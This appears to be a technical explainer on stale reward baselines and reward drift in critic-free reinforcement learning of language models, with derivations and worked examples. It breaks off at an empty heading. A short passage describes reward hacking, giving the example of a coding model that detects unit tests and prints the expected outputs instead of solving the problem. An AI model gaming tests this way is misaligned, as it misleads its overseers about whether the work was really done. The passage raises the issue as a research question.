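# Stale baselines and reward drift in critic-free reinforcement learning of language models

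## What is a reward baseline, and when does it go stale?

In reinforcement learning of language models, a reward baseline is a reference value that the training algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates the model. Critic-free methods compute the baseline from other rewards instead of using a second neural network to predict it. Some of these methods use rewards from earlier in the training run. Because the model has changed since then, the baseline can become stale, meaning that it lags behind the model's current rewards.

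### Rewards, updates and variance

A training step starts with a prompt x, such as a maths problem. The model generates a response y, and a reward source gives it a numerical reward r. The reward source may be a reward model (a network trained on human judgements), a language model that grades against a rubric, or a program that checks the final answer. The model being trained, called the policy, is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. Its expected reward, V(x), is the average reward it would get if it answered x many times under the current reward source. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(x) is the policy's success rate on x.

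REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns the reward into a change in the model's parameters θ:

change in θ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here η is a small step size, b is the baseline, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable. The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage produces no update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) explains that most later algorithms keep this form. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the size of an update.

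If the baseline b does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it changes the variance of the updates (how widely single updates scatter around their average) but not the average itself.

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, A and B, with rewards of 11 and 9. The policy picks each half the time, and one parameter sets its preference for A. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With no baseline, sampling A gives an update of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and sampling B gives 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. The average update is 0.5, which favors the better response, but each update is about ten times that size and half of them point the wrong way. With a baseline of 10, which is V(x), sampling A gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and sampling B gives (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5, so the average is unchanged and the updates no longer vary.

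Real training runs are messier than this, but the effect is still large. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on maths problems and found that a baseline built from past rewards cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly half compared with raw rewards. Removing the baseline sharply lowered the model's score on AIME 25, a competition maths benchmark. Xu and Ding treat V(x) as the baseline that minimizes variance. The exact minimizer also weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient, but nearly every method targets V(x) because it is simpler.

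### Critics, and why many methods dropped them

V(x) is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it. The classic estimator is a critic, a second network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward to come. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, trains a critic alongside the policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a reward model usually stays fixed during training, while the critic must track the expected return of a policy that keeps changing. A critic can therefore lag behind the policy too, even though it is trained at every step.

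The critic also takes up a lot of memory. It is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and PPO has to hold up to four models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, *Back to Basics*, 2024). The critic is also hard to train well because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Sparse right-or-wrong rewards make an accurate critic even harder to learn, according to *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026).

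Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether language models need such aggressive variance reduction. PPO has a setting, λ, that trades variance against bias. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpful and harmless dialogue, reward was highest at the λ with the most variance and the least bias, and it fell steadily as they accepted more bias to reduce variance. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the destabilizing updates that PPO was built to prevent seldom occur. Across their datasets and models, plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

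DeepSeekMath introduced the most popular replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use on a much larger model. By September 2026, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) described the whole recipe for reasoning models as having converged on baselines from several samples of the same prompt. Some methods still use critics, such as *FOCUS* (2026), which trains one for agents that work through long tasks. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show why a critic might be useful there. GRPO estimates the expected reward from the prompt only, but the right reference value changes from turn to turn when a task gives rewards along the way.

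### The group baseline

GRPO samples G responses to the same prompt from the policy and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each reward to get the advantage, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models, gives each response its own baseline, the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. If four responses to one problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's baseline is 1/4 for all of them, while RLOO's is 0 for the first response and 1/3 for each of the others.

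| | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GRPO advantage before scaling | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage divided by the standard deviation, 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO baseline | 0 | 0.33 |
| RLOO advantage | +1 | −0.33 |

The RLOO advantages are the unscaled GRPO advantages times 4/3, and Lambert shows that for a group of G responses the factor is always G/(G − 1). With both methods the four advantages sum to zero, so they only measure how each response scored relative to the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where the rewards are nearly equal, so a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step.

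A group baseline is current because its rewards come from the same prompt, the same reward source and nearly the same policy as the response it is compared with. It can still be noisy. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, the mean reward of eight responses typically differs from the true success rate by about 0.18.

### Two costs of sampling in groups

If all four responses had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean of 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The advantages are also all 0 when all four responses are right. This is called a degenerate group, a zero-variance group, a silent group or, in Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), advantage collapse. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that the problem affects any baseline built from the group, so switching from GRPO to RLOO does not help.

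If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses is degenerate with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to show where generation is wasted. With eight responses, the probability is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 43% at p = 0.9, so degenerate groups become more common as the policy gets closer to always solving a prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a steadily growing number of prompts on which every response was correct. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, with eight responses per prompt, the share of samples in degenerate groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. Degenerate groups can be less common on other tasks. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to judge image quality, reports 3,282 out of 20,832 groups, or 15.75%.

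DAPO keeps sampling prompts and discards the degenerate groups until the batch is full. Generating the discarded responses still uses compute. Xu and Ding calculate that at a 10% success rate, it takes about ten responses on average to get at least one success and one failure. DAPO argues that the slowest responses dominate generation time anyway, and reports reaching the same score sooner with the filter than without it. In MR-IQA-2, filtering gave slightly better scores but required 1.866 times as many sampled responses and about 40% more time per epoch, so its developers went back to plain GRPO. These results are compatible, since filtering improves each training step but requires more compute per step, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the hardware and the task.

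The other drawback is the sampling itself, which affects healthy groups too. DeepSeekMath drew 64 responses per question and DAPO drew 16. Computing the baseline also has to wait for the slowest response in the group. The delay is worst for agents, whose tasks vary widely in length. Xu and Ding simulated such a workload and found a group waiting 508 seconds for its last response when most had finished within 133. Collecting 24 responses took 486 seconds with groups and 112 seconds without them. They simulated waiting times and did not train a model, so these results measure throughput but not how well the resulting model would learn.

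A baseline from outside the group solves both problems. It requires only one response per prompt, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that scoring responses against a fixed reference gives a nonzero update even when every response in a group earns the same reward. But the sign of that update depends entirely on whether the reference is above or below the shared reward, so an error in the reference matters more than it would in a group with mixed rewards.

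### Baselines from past rewards

The cheapest outside reference is the run's own history. Write rₜ for the average reward at training step t and bₜ for the baseline in use at that step. Three historical baselines cover most of what people do:

- The cumulative mean averages every reward so far: bₜ = (r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / (t − 1).
- The exponential moving average shifts the previous baseline a fraction α of the way toward the newest reward, so that old rewards fade gradually: bₜ = (1 − α) bₜ₋₁ + α rₜ₋₁.
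- The sliding window averages the last k rewards and forgets everything older: bₜ = (rₜ₋ₖ + … + rₜ₋₁) / k.

Ahmadian and colleagues present the cumulative mean as a strong choice that needs no tuning. They call it a moving average, which makes it easy to confuse with the other two. They found the RLOO baseline much more effective, but it requires more sampling.

The formulas don't specify which rewards go into the history. A run can keep one history for all prompts, one for each prompt, as Xu and Ding do, or one for each cluster of similar prompts, as Chang and colleagues do. The per-prompt and per-cluster methods both compute the advantage before adding the new reward to the history, which keeps the baseline independent of the response being evaluated.

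### Baseline error and its parts

The baseline error, b − V(x), is negative when the baseline is too low and positive when it is too high. In the example with responses worth 11 and 9, a baseline of 8 has an error of −2, so even the worse response gets a positive advantage.

A baseline's error can come from sampling noise as well as staleness. Suppose the policy solved a prompt 40% of the time when ten attempts were recorded, and five happened to succeed, giving a baseline of 0.5. The policy has since improved and now solves the prompt 70% of the time, so the baseline error is −0.2. Sampling noise contributed +0.1 to that error, and staleness, caused by the policy's improvement since the rewards were recorded, contributed −0.3. Anyone who looked only at the total error would underestimate the staleness by a third.

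Misfit arises when unlike prompts share a history. If the policy solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and both feed one average in equal numbers, the baseline settles near 0.5. It is 0.4 too low for the easy prompt and 0.4 too high for the hard one, and it stays that way even if nothing ever changes. All of this fits in one identity:

b − V(x) = (b − b*) + (b* − M) + (M − V(x))

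Here b* is the value the baseline would have if every past reward had equalled its expected value at the time, and M is the current expected reward averaged over the prompts that now contribute to the history. The bracketed terms are, in order, sampling noise, staleness and misfit. With a separate history for each prompt, M equals V(x), so the misfit is zero.

Reducing one kind of baseline error can increase another. Averaging over more rewards reduces noise, but the extra rewards are older and add staleness whenever expected reward is changing. Keeping a separate average for each prompt removes misfit, but each average then contains fewer rewards, with long gaps between them. The size of the lag depends on the averaging rule and on how fast rewards change.

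### What makes rewards drift

Reward drift is a change in expected reward during training. The most obvious cause is that the policy improves, which is the purpose of training. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from near 0% to 50%. Late in such a run, a baseline that still averaged in rewards from the early steps would be well below the model's current expected reward.

The mix of prompts can change even when the policy does not. DAPO's filter removes prompts that the policy always solves, and Xu and Ding's sampler more often picks prompts with a success rate near one half. Either one changes the average reward in the batch, so a reward history shared across prompts goes stale, though a history kept for a single prompt is not affected.

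A baseline can also go stale when the reward source changes. DeepSeekMath describes an iterative version of GRPO that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's own recent responses, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. After such an update, the same response can receive a different score, so the rewards in the history are no longer on the current scale. Editing a grading rubric or fixing a bug in an answer checker has the same effect, and either change can happen between one training step and the next.

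### Stale responses are a different problem

In asynchronous training, "stale" usually refers to responses. Many systems, as Lambert describes, generate responses on one set of processors and update the policy on another, and the copy of the policy that generates responses runs slightly behind. The learner then trains on off-policy data, meaning responses from an earlier or different policy than the one it is updating. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, with a cap on the ratio.

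That ratio does not correct b. The baseline can be badly out of date even in a fully synchronous run with fresh responses. An asynchronous run with group baselines can train on old responses without keeping any reward history. Its group mean estimates the expected reward of the slightly older policy that generated the responses, so the baseline is only as old as they are, whereas a historical baseline can average over hundreds of steps.

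### Rising rewards and reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. For example, a coding model might detect the unit tests and print the expected outputs without solving the problem. Reward numbers alone can fail to distinguish this from real improvement, because in both cases average reward rises and a historical baseline lags behind it.

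Does a stale baseline distort optimization, and if so, does it change where training ends up or only how noisy training is? Can it also mask reward hacking, or even make it worse?

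## How far does a historical baseline lag behind a changing reward?

A historical baseline lags by the amount expected reward has changed since its rewards were collected. If expected reward rises by v at every step, a reward from j steps ago came from a policy whose expected reward was j × v lower. A baseline that averages old rewards is therefore below the current expected reward by v times their average age. This lag appears in the baseline error as negative staleness, so a lag of 0.04 is a staleness of −0.04.

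Assume that each reward in the history equals the expected reward at its step plus independent noise with variance s², and that all prompts are equally hard, which removes misfit. In the running example, a model's success rate climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 over 500 steps, so v = 0.001, and one right-or-wrong reward enters the history at each step. The variance of such a reward is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and somewhat lower on either side, so s² = 0.25 is slightly cautious.

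### Lag and noise on a steady climb

After n rewards, the ages in a cumulative mean run from 1 to n and average (n + 1)/2, so the lag is v(n + 1)/2. The noise variance is s²/n. At step 500 the history holds 499 rewards and the lag is 0.25, so the baseline is near 0.45 while the model succeeds 70% of the time. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so the baseline looks steady even though it is far too low. If the success rate then levelled off at 0.7, the cumulative mean would still be 0.125 too low at step 1,000.

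A sliding window acts as a cumulative mean until it holds k rewards, then drops the oldest reward each time it adds a new one. From then on, its lag stays at v(k + 1)/2 and its noise variance at s²/k.

The exponential average puts weight α on the newest reward, α(1 − α) on the one before, α(1 − α)² on the one before that, and so on. The average age under these weights is 1/α. The same result follows from watching the lag itself. Each update removes a fraction α of the lag, and the next step of improvement adds v:

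new lag = (1 − α) × old lag + v

The lag stops changing when it reaches v/α. With α = 0.025, this limit is 0.04, and a baseline that starts out correct reaches half that lag in about 27 steps. The noise variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights, or s²α/(2 − α). Course notes from Montana State University give the formula for a short history of n rewards, which multiplies this variance by 1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ. That factor is practically 1 by step 500.

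Forecasters have long used average age to compare the two methods. Nau (2014) explains in *Forecasting with moving averages* that a window and an exponential average lag turning points by the same amount when 1/α = (k + 1)/2. Substituting α = 2/(k + 1) into the noise formula gives exactly s²/k, so the two also have the same noise and work equally well when the reward rises at a constant rate.

These formulas all use rewards from before the current step. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper on a neural-network optimizer, derives the lag for an exponential average that includes the current observation and gets v/α − v, which is smaller by one step's drift. When the baseline is updated with one reward at a time, this smaller lag doesn't improve the advantage estimate. If b is the old baseline, the updated one is (1 − α)b + αr, and subtracting that from r leaves (1 − α)(r −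 b), which has the same sign as the old advantage and is slightly smaller in magnitude.

### The best memory

To balance lag against noise, one reasonable target is the baseline's mean squared error, which is the squared lag plus the noise variance:

- Sliding window: v²(k + 1)²/4 + s²/k
- Exponential average: v²/α² + s²α/(2 − α)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives k²(k + 1) = 2s²/v² for the window and α³ = (v²/s²)(2 − α)² for the exponential average. When drift per step is small compared with the noise, k + 1 is close to k and 2 − α is close to 2, so

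k ≈ (2s²/v²)^(1/3) and α ≈ (4v²/s²)^(1/3)

*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* gives the same expression for α. In the example, the best window is about 79 steps and the best α is about 0.025. "Typical error" in the table is the root mean squared error.

| | Cumulative mean | Sliding window | Exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on a steady climb | v(n + 1)/2 | v(k + 1)/2 | v/α |
| Noise variance | s²/n | s²/k | s²α/(2 − α) |
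| Best memory | no setting to choose | k ≈ (2s²/v²)^(1/3) | α ≈ (4v²/s²)^(1/3) |
| Setting in the example | n = 499 | k = 79 | α = 0.025 |
| Lag at step 500 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Typical error | 0.251 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Even the best setting leaves the baseline too low while rewards are rising. At the optimum, the noise variance is about twice the squared lag, and forgetting faster would add more to the variance than it took off the squared lag. At step 80 the cumulative mean averages 79 rewards, the same number as the best window, so it briefly reaches the optimum. After that it gets worse for as long as rewards keep rising.

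Because of the cube roots, v only needs to be known roughly. A guess that is wrong by a factor of 2.8 changes the window by only a factor of 2. In the example, a window of 40 raises the typical error from 0.069 to 0.082, and a window of 158 raises it to 0.089. Nau finds a similarly flat minimum on a fluctuating series, where forecast errors were 101, 98 and 100 for α of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 106 for α = 0.1. Forecast errors look flatter than baseline errors, though, because they include the noise in the next observation, which no setting can remove.

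It matters more whether s² is the variance of a single reward or of an average. If the history records the mean of 64 independent responses per step, s² falls from 0.25 to about 0.004, the best window shrinks to about 20 steps, and the typical error falls to about 0.017. Correlated noise increases both the best window and the error. For example, if a data loader serves easy prompts for a while and then hard ones, neighbouring rewards err in the same direction and averaging them cancels less noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) accounts for this with a factor τ that multiplies the noise variance. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5 and halves with each further step, τ is 3, and the best window in the example grows from 79 to about 114 steps.

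Khodadadian's main theorem covers a broader class of trackers with a constant update rate. For an exponential average of rewards, it bounds the total squared error by a starting term plus, at each step, the noise and lag terms derived above. The paper's recommended rate has a 2 where the formula above has a 4, because it minimizes a simpler and looser bound. This makes little difference. In the example, the paper's rate is α = 0.02, which gives a typical error of 0.071.

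Khodadadian also proves a lower bound for normally distributed noise. In the worst case over targets with a given amount of movement, mean squared error must grow at least in proportion to s^(4/3) v^(2/3), even if the estimator can use future observations. A well-tuned exponential average has the same growth rate. The constant in the proof is tiny (1/4096), so the bound gives little information about how much another estimator could improve on that average at a particular v and s². Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, use a memory that grows with the same power of 1/v, though their aim is to choose good actions.

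A baseline can still do better than the worst-case bound on an easy path, such as a straight climb. Nau describes Holt's method, which keeps running estimates of both the level and the slope and adds them. On a steady climb, its average lag goes to zero. But estimating the slope adds noise, and when rewards flatten out, the baseline overshoots until the slope estimate catches up. In Nau's example, software that tuned the method on one-step forecasts smoothed the slope so heavily that the forecast kept rising after the series had visibly turned down.

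### A sudden jump

Now suppose expected reward is constant for n steps and then jumps by J. After m further rewards, a fraction n/(n + m) of the cumulative mean still comes from before the jump, so the baseline is off by J × n/(n + m), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. The exponential average is off by J(1 − α)ᵐ, since it loses a fixed fraction of the error with each reward. The window is off by J(1 − m/k) until m reaches k, when it no longer contains any rewards from before the jump.

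For a jump of 0.2 after 500 rewards, the remaining lag is:

| Rewards since the jump | Cumulative mean | Window, k = 79 | Exponential average, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.192 | 0.149 | 0.121 |
| 79 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.100 | 0 | under 0.001 |

After a jump in the reward, the exponential average recovers faster at first, but the window overtakes it after about 63 rewards. The two methods differ here even when they have the same lag and noise on a climb. A bad starting value has the same effect as a jump. If the exponential average starts at 0 when the model already succeeds 20% of the time, the initial error of −0.2 fades on the schedule in the last column.

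A jump also causes more total squared lag than a gradual change of the same size. With α = 0.025, the squared lags after a single jump of 0.5 add up to about 5.1. If the same rise is spread over 500 steps and the baseline starts out correct, they add up to about 0.7. This is why Khodadadian measures movement by the sum of squared changes. A memory tuned to a smooth climb can be far too long for a run with occasional jumps. The formulas for the best k and α do not apply to such a run because they assume a constant v.

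### Falling rewards

The derivations also hold when v is negative. If expected reward falls by 0.001 per step, the window and the exponential average in the example settle 0.04 above it, so the error has the opposite sign from when reward rises. Rewards can fall because the prompts get harder, a grader becomes stricter, or training has damaged the model.

When rewards start to fall after a rise, a historical baseline stays too low for a while before it becomes too high. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over 500 steps and then falls at the same speed. The window of 79 stays too low for about 23 steps of the decline, and the exponential average for about 27. The cumulative mean stays too low and keeps rising for about 207 steps, by which time the success rate has dropped to 0.49.

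### Setting the update rate with a Kalman filter

The best update rate α depends on drift and noise, which are not known in advance. The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, computes an update rate from assumptions about both. Its simplest form treats expected reward as a random walk, which changes at each step by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance Q. Each observed reward is the expected reward plus noise with variance R.

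The filter stores the baseline and a variance P that measures its uncertainty. Before each reward, it adds Q to P because the expected reward may have changed. It then moves the baseline a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way toward the new reward and multiplies P by 1 − K. K, the Kalman gain, plays the same role as α.

If the drift variance Q is zero and the starting value carries no weight, the gain for the n-th reward is 1/n, and the filter computes the cumulative mean. This is the right choice for someone who is sure that expected reward never changes. With any positive Q, the gain settles to a constant, and from then on the filter is an exponential average. When Q is small compared with the noise variance R, the gain takes longer to settle, and its final value is close to √(Q/R).

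*K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) uses this Kalman filter to normalize rewards in two small control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, whereas KRPO applies a Kalman filter to language models. Xia and Li chose Q and R by grid search for each task, so they still had to tune the filter, with Q and R in place of α. A successful search also doesn't confirm the assumed drift or noise, because different pairs of Q and R can give the same gain K (*Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics*, 2015). Their algorithm updates the baseline before subtracting it from the reward, but this only multiplies the difference between the reward and the previous baseline by 1 − K.

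The random-walk assumption poorly fits a model that keeps improving. In the running example, expected reward changes by 0.001 per step. If we set Q = 0.001² to match that change and R = 0.25, the gain settles at about 0.002 instead of 0.025, and the lag approaches 0.5. If the baseline starts out correct and the gain is already at that value, the lag reaches about 0.32 after 500 steps, while P implies a typical error of only 0.022.

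This is because the steps of a random walk mostly cancel, while the steps of a climb add up. After 100 steps, a random walk with this Q has typically moved 0.01, but the example's success rate has moved 0.1. A gain of 0.025 requires a Q of about 0.00016, which corresponds to random steps nearly 13 times as large as the real ones.

*Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (Kurt and Orguner, 2025) analyses this kind of mismatch for filters that follow a fixed path. The estimates become biased, and the filter's variance P no longer matches its real error, which is the noise variance plus the squared bias. A small P is therefore not evidence that a baseline is current.

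Estimating the noise during the run can make the lag worse. Xia and Li also tested a version that updates the noise estimate R from the squared gap between each reward and the previous baseline. When the baseline lags, that gap includes the lag as well as the noise, so R rises, the gain falls, and the baseline lags further. This follows from the update rule, but Xia and Li did not report it as a failure in their tasks.

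Khodadadian avoids assuming a drift rate by running several averages with different update rates and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Comparing them fairly requires an additional unbiased observation of the current target. In language-model training, that could be another response sampled from the current policy. A historical baseline is attractive mainly because it requires fewer samples, so the extra response would reduce that benefit.

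### When each prompt has its own clock

If each prompt keeps its own history, the baseline for a prompt changes only when the training run visits that prompt. The same formulas apply, with one visit as the unit of time. If g steps pass between visits, expected reward changes by gv per visit. The lag of an exponential average becomes gv/α, and the best window becomes about (2s²/(g²v²))^(1/3) visits.

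Keeping v = 0.001 and s² = 0.25, and recording one reward per visit, the best windows are:

| Steps between visits | Drift per visit | Best window, in visits | Lag | Noise, standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 79 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 17 | 0.09 | 0.121 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.289 | 0.35 |

With a large training set, many steps usually pass between visits to the same prompt. A run that draws 128 prompts per step from a set of 12,800 visits each prompt about once every 100 steps. At that gap, a historical baseline has about twice the error of a group baseline computed from eight fresh responses, even with the best window. The group baseline's error is about 0.18 at a 50% success rate. With a gap of 10 steps, the historical baseline is slightly more accurate than the group baseline and needs one response per visit instead of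 eight.

The last row also describes a steady climb that a 500-step run is too short to reach, since it would visit each prompt only five times. A constant baseline of 0.45, the midpoint of the example's climb, would have a typical error of about 0.14 over the run. Choosing that baseline requires knowing the midpoint in advance, but its error shows how little a sparse history adds when the model changes this fast.

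An update rate that suits a shared history can be far too slow for a per-prompt baseline. With α = 0.025, an exponential average still gives 88% of its weight to the starting value after five visits to a prompt. Using one rate for every prompt also adds error. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* proves that one shared memory has a strictly higher total error than separately tuned memories whenever the ratio of drift to noise differs between the quantities being tracked. Per-prompt baselines meet this condition because rewards rise quickly on some prompts and barely change on others.

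Training may also sample some prompts more often than others. Xu and Ding sample each prompt in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05, where p is its estimated success rate. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.55, and one with an estimate of 0 gets 0.05, so the second is sampled one eleventh as often. If the model starts to solve the second prompt, its baseline will be slow to reflect the change.

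One remedy is to give old rewards less weight as time passes. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) multiplies their weights by e^(−δ/T) after a gap of δ, where a larger T makes the weights decay more slowly. Xu and Ding reduce the weights according to how much the policy has changed since the last visit. Both rules make the next reward count for more after a long gap, but neither improves the baseline for the first response after the gap, because shrinking all the old weights by the same factor does not change their weighted average. If the reward climbs steadily, the baseline for that response therefore lags by at least g × v, or 0.1 with 100 steps between visits, even if the history keeps only the latest reward.

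## Does a stale baseline bias the policy gradient?

A stale baseline does not bias the policy gradient in on-policy training. If the algorithm fixes the baseline before the current policy generates the response, the baseline's age does not change the average update. In the running example, the cumulative mean is 0.25 too low by step 500, but this error cancels on average. It stops cancelling when the baseline depends on the response, when training rescales or clips the advantages, or when an older policy generated the responses.

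### Why the baseline cancels

The expected REINFORCE update for a prompt x is the average of (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x) over responses y. The baseline contributes −b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x). Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, that average is

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. Probabilities always add up to 1, so no update can make every response more likely at once, and an equal push on all of them averages out to nothing.

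In the earlier example with responses worth 11 and 9, a baseline of 8 gives an update of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for B. The average is 0.5, the same as with a baseline of 0 or 10.

The proof needs four conditions:

- The response comes from the policy whose gradient the update uses.
- Given the prompt and everything that happened earlier in the run, the baseline is independent of the response.
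- Each advantage enters the update as r − b, with no clipping and no factor that depends on the response.
- Every response that the policy generates enters the update, whatever its reward.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states the second condition as a requirement that the baseline depend only on the prompt. A historical baseline also depends on earlier rewards, but those are known before the policy starts its response, so the proof applies separately at each step.

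The result applies to the average update over all the responses the policy could give at one step. Training uses only the sampled responses, and the update from each one still depends on the baseline, so the baseline can affect the course of a run.

The fourth condition is easy to break by accident. For example, a pipeline that discards responses over a length limit trains on a different distribution from the one the policy generates. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that dropping some low-reward responses also biases the gradient, even when the current policy generated every response.

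### Baselines that depend on the response

If the baseline is a function b(y) of the response, it adds −Σ π(y | x) b(y) ∇ log π(y | x) to the expected policy gradient. This term is minus the gradient of the expected value of b(y), so the policy is optimized for the reward minus b(y) instead of the reward alone.

GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward with weight 1/G. This multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, which is 0.875 for a group of eight responses and 0.984 for 64. The gradient's direction doesn't change, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

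A historical baseline has the same problem if it already includes the new reward. With an exponential average, this multiplies every advantage by 1 − α, as described earlier, but if each prompt has its own cumulative mean, the factor on the nth visit is (n − 1)/n. The policy learns nothing from its first visit to a prompt, half as much as it should from the second, and 90% as much from the tenth. Training therefore favors prompts that the policy has already visited often.

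A baseline that depends on the response's length can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose a run keeps separate reward histories for short and long responses, and long responses have earned 0.3 more on average. Subtracting each group's average from its rewards removes the policy's incentive to write longer responses, even if they succeed because they are longer.

### Centring and scaling a batch

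Many implementations, including Xu and Ding's, normalize advantages across a batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the baseline lags by the same amount on every prompt, every advantage rises by that amount, and subtracting the mean removes the increase.

If the lag differs between prompts, subtracting the mean advantage removes only the average lag. Suppose the baseline is 0.3 too low on half the prompts and correct on the rest. Subtracting the mean lowers every advantage by about 0.15, so the first half behave as if their baseline were 0.15 too low, and the second half as if theirs were 0.15 too high. The on-policy gradient is still unbiased, apart from a factor of (N − 1)/N for a batch of N responses, because each response is independent of the other advantages in the batch.

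Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the step size. With one response per prompt in a large batch, the variance of the advantages is the average variance of rewards on a single prompt plus the variance of the baseline error across prompts. In this example, the second term is 0.0225. If the policy succeeds half the time on every prompt, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.52 and the update shrinks by 4%. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.26 and the update shrinks by 18%.

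A poorly fitting baseline can shrink updates much more. In the earlier example, where prompts with success rates of 90% and 10% share a baseline of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.3, so updates are 40% smaller. Optimizers such as Adam would undo much of this shrinkage if it is steady, because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradient.

GRPO's divisor varies by prompt, and this changes the objective even when the baseline is exact. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the expected update on a prompt with success rate p is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO optimizes an arcsine transformation of expected reward.

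### Responses from an older policy

In asynchronous training, the responses come from an older copy of the policy, called the behaviour policy and usually written μ. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, warn that the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. Sampling can therefore fail to be exactly on-policy in a synchronous run too.

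The baseline's contribution is now −b times the average of ∇ log π under μ, which need not be zero. It has a simple interpretation in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(μ, π) = Σ μ(y | x) log [μ(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Only π depends on the parameters being trained, so the gradient of this divergence is −Σ μ ∇ log π, and the baseline term is

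−b Σ μ(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b ∇KL(μ, π)

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive baseline pushes the policy π away from the policy μ that generated the data, while a negative one pulls it closer. Lowering any baseline by δ adds −δ ∇KL(μ, π) to the gradient, which pulls π towards μ, and raising it has the opposite effect. The paper notes that this term vanishes when μ = π, as the on-policy proof requires.

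Suppose μ chose A and B equally often, and the current policy chooses A 60% of the time. The average update is −0.5 + 0.1b. With no baseline it is −0.5, which moves the policy back towards 50% even though A is the better response. With a baseline of 10 it is +0.5, close to the true gradient of 0.48.

The 0.1 that multiplies b is the difference between the two policies' probabilities for A. A baseline that is 2 too low therefore changes the average update by 0.2 in this example. If the current policy instead chose A 51% of the time, the change would be only 0.02, so a stale baseline adds little bias when responses are only slightly out of date.

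### Importance weights and clipping

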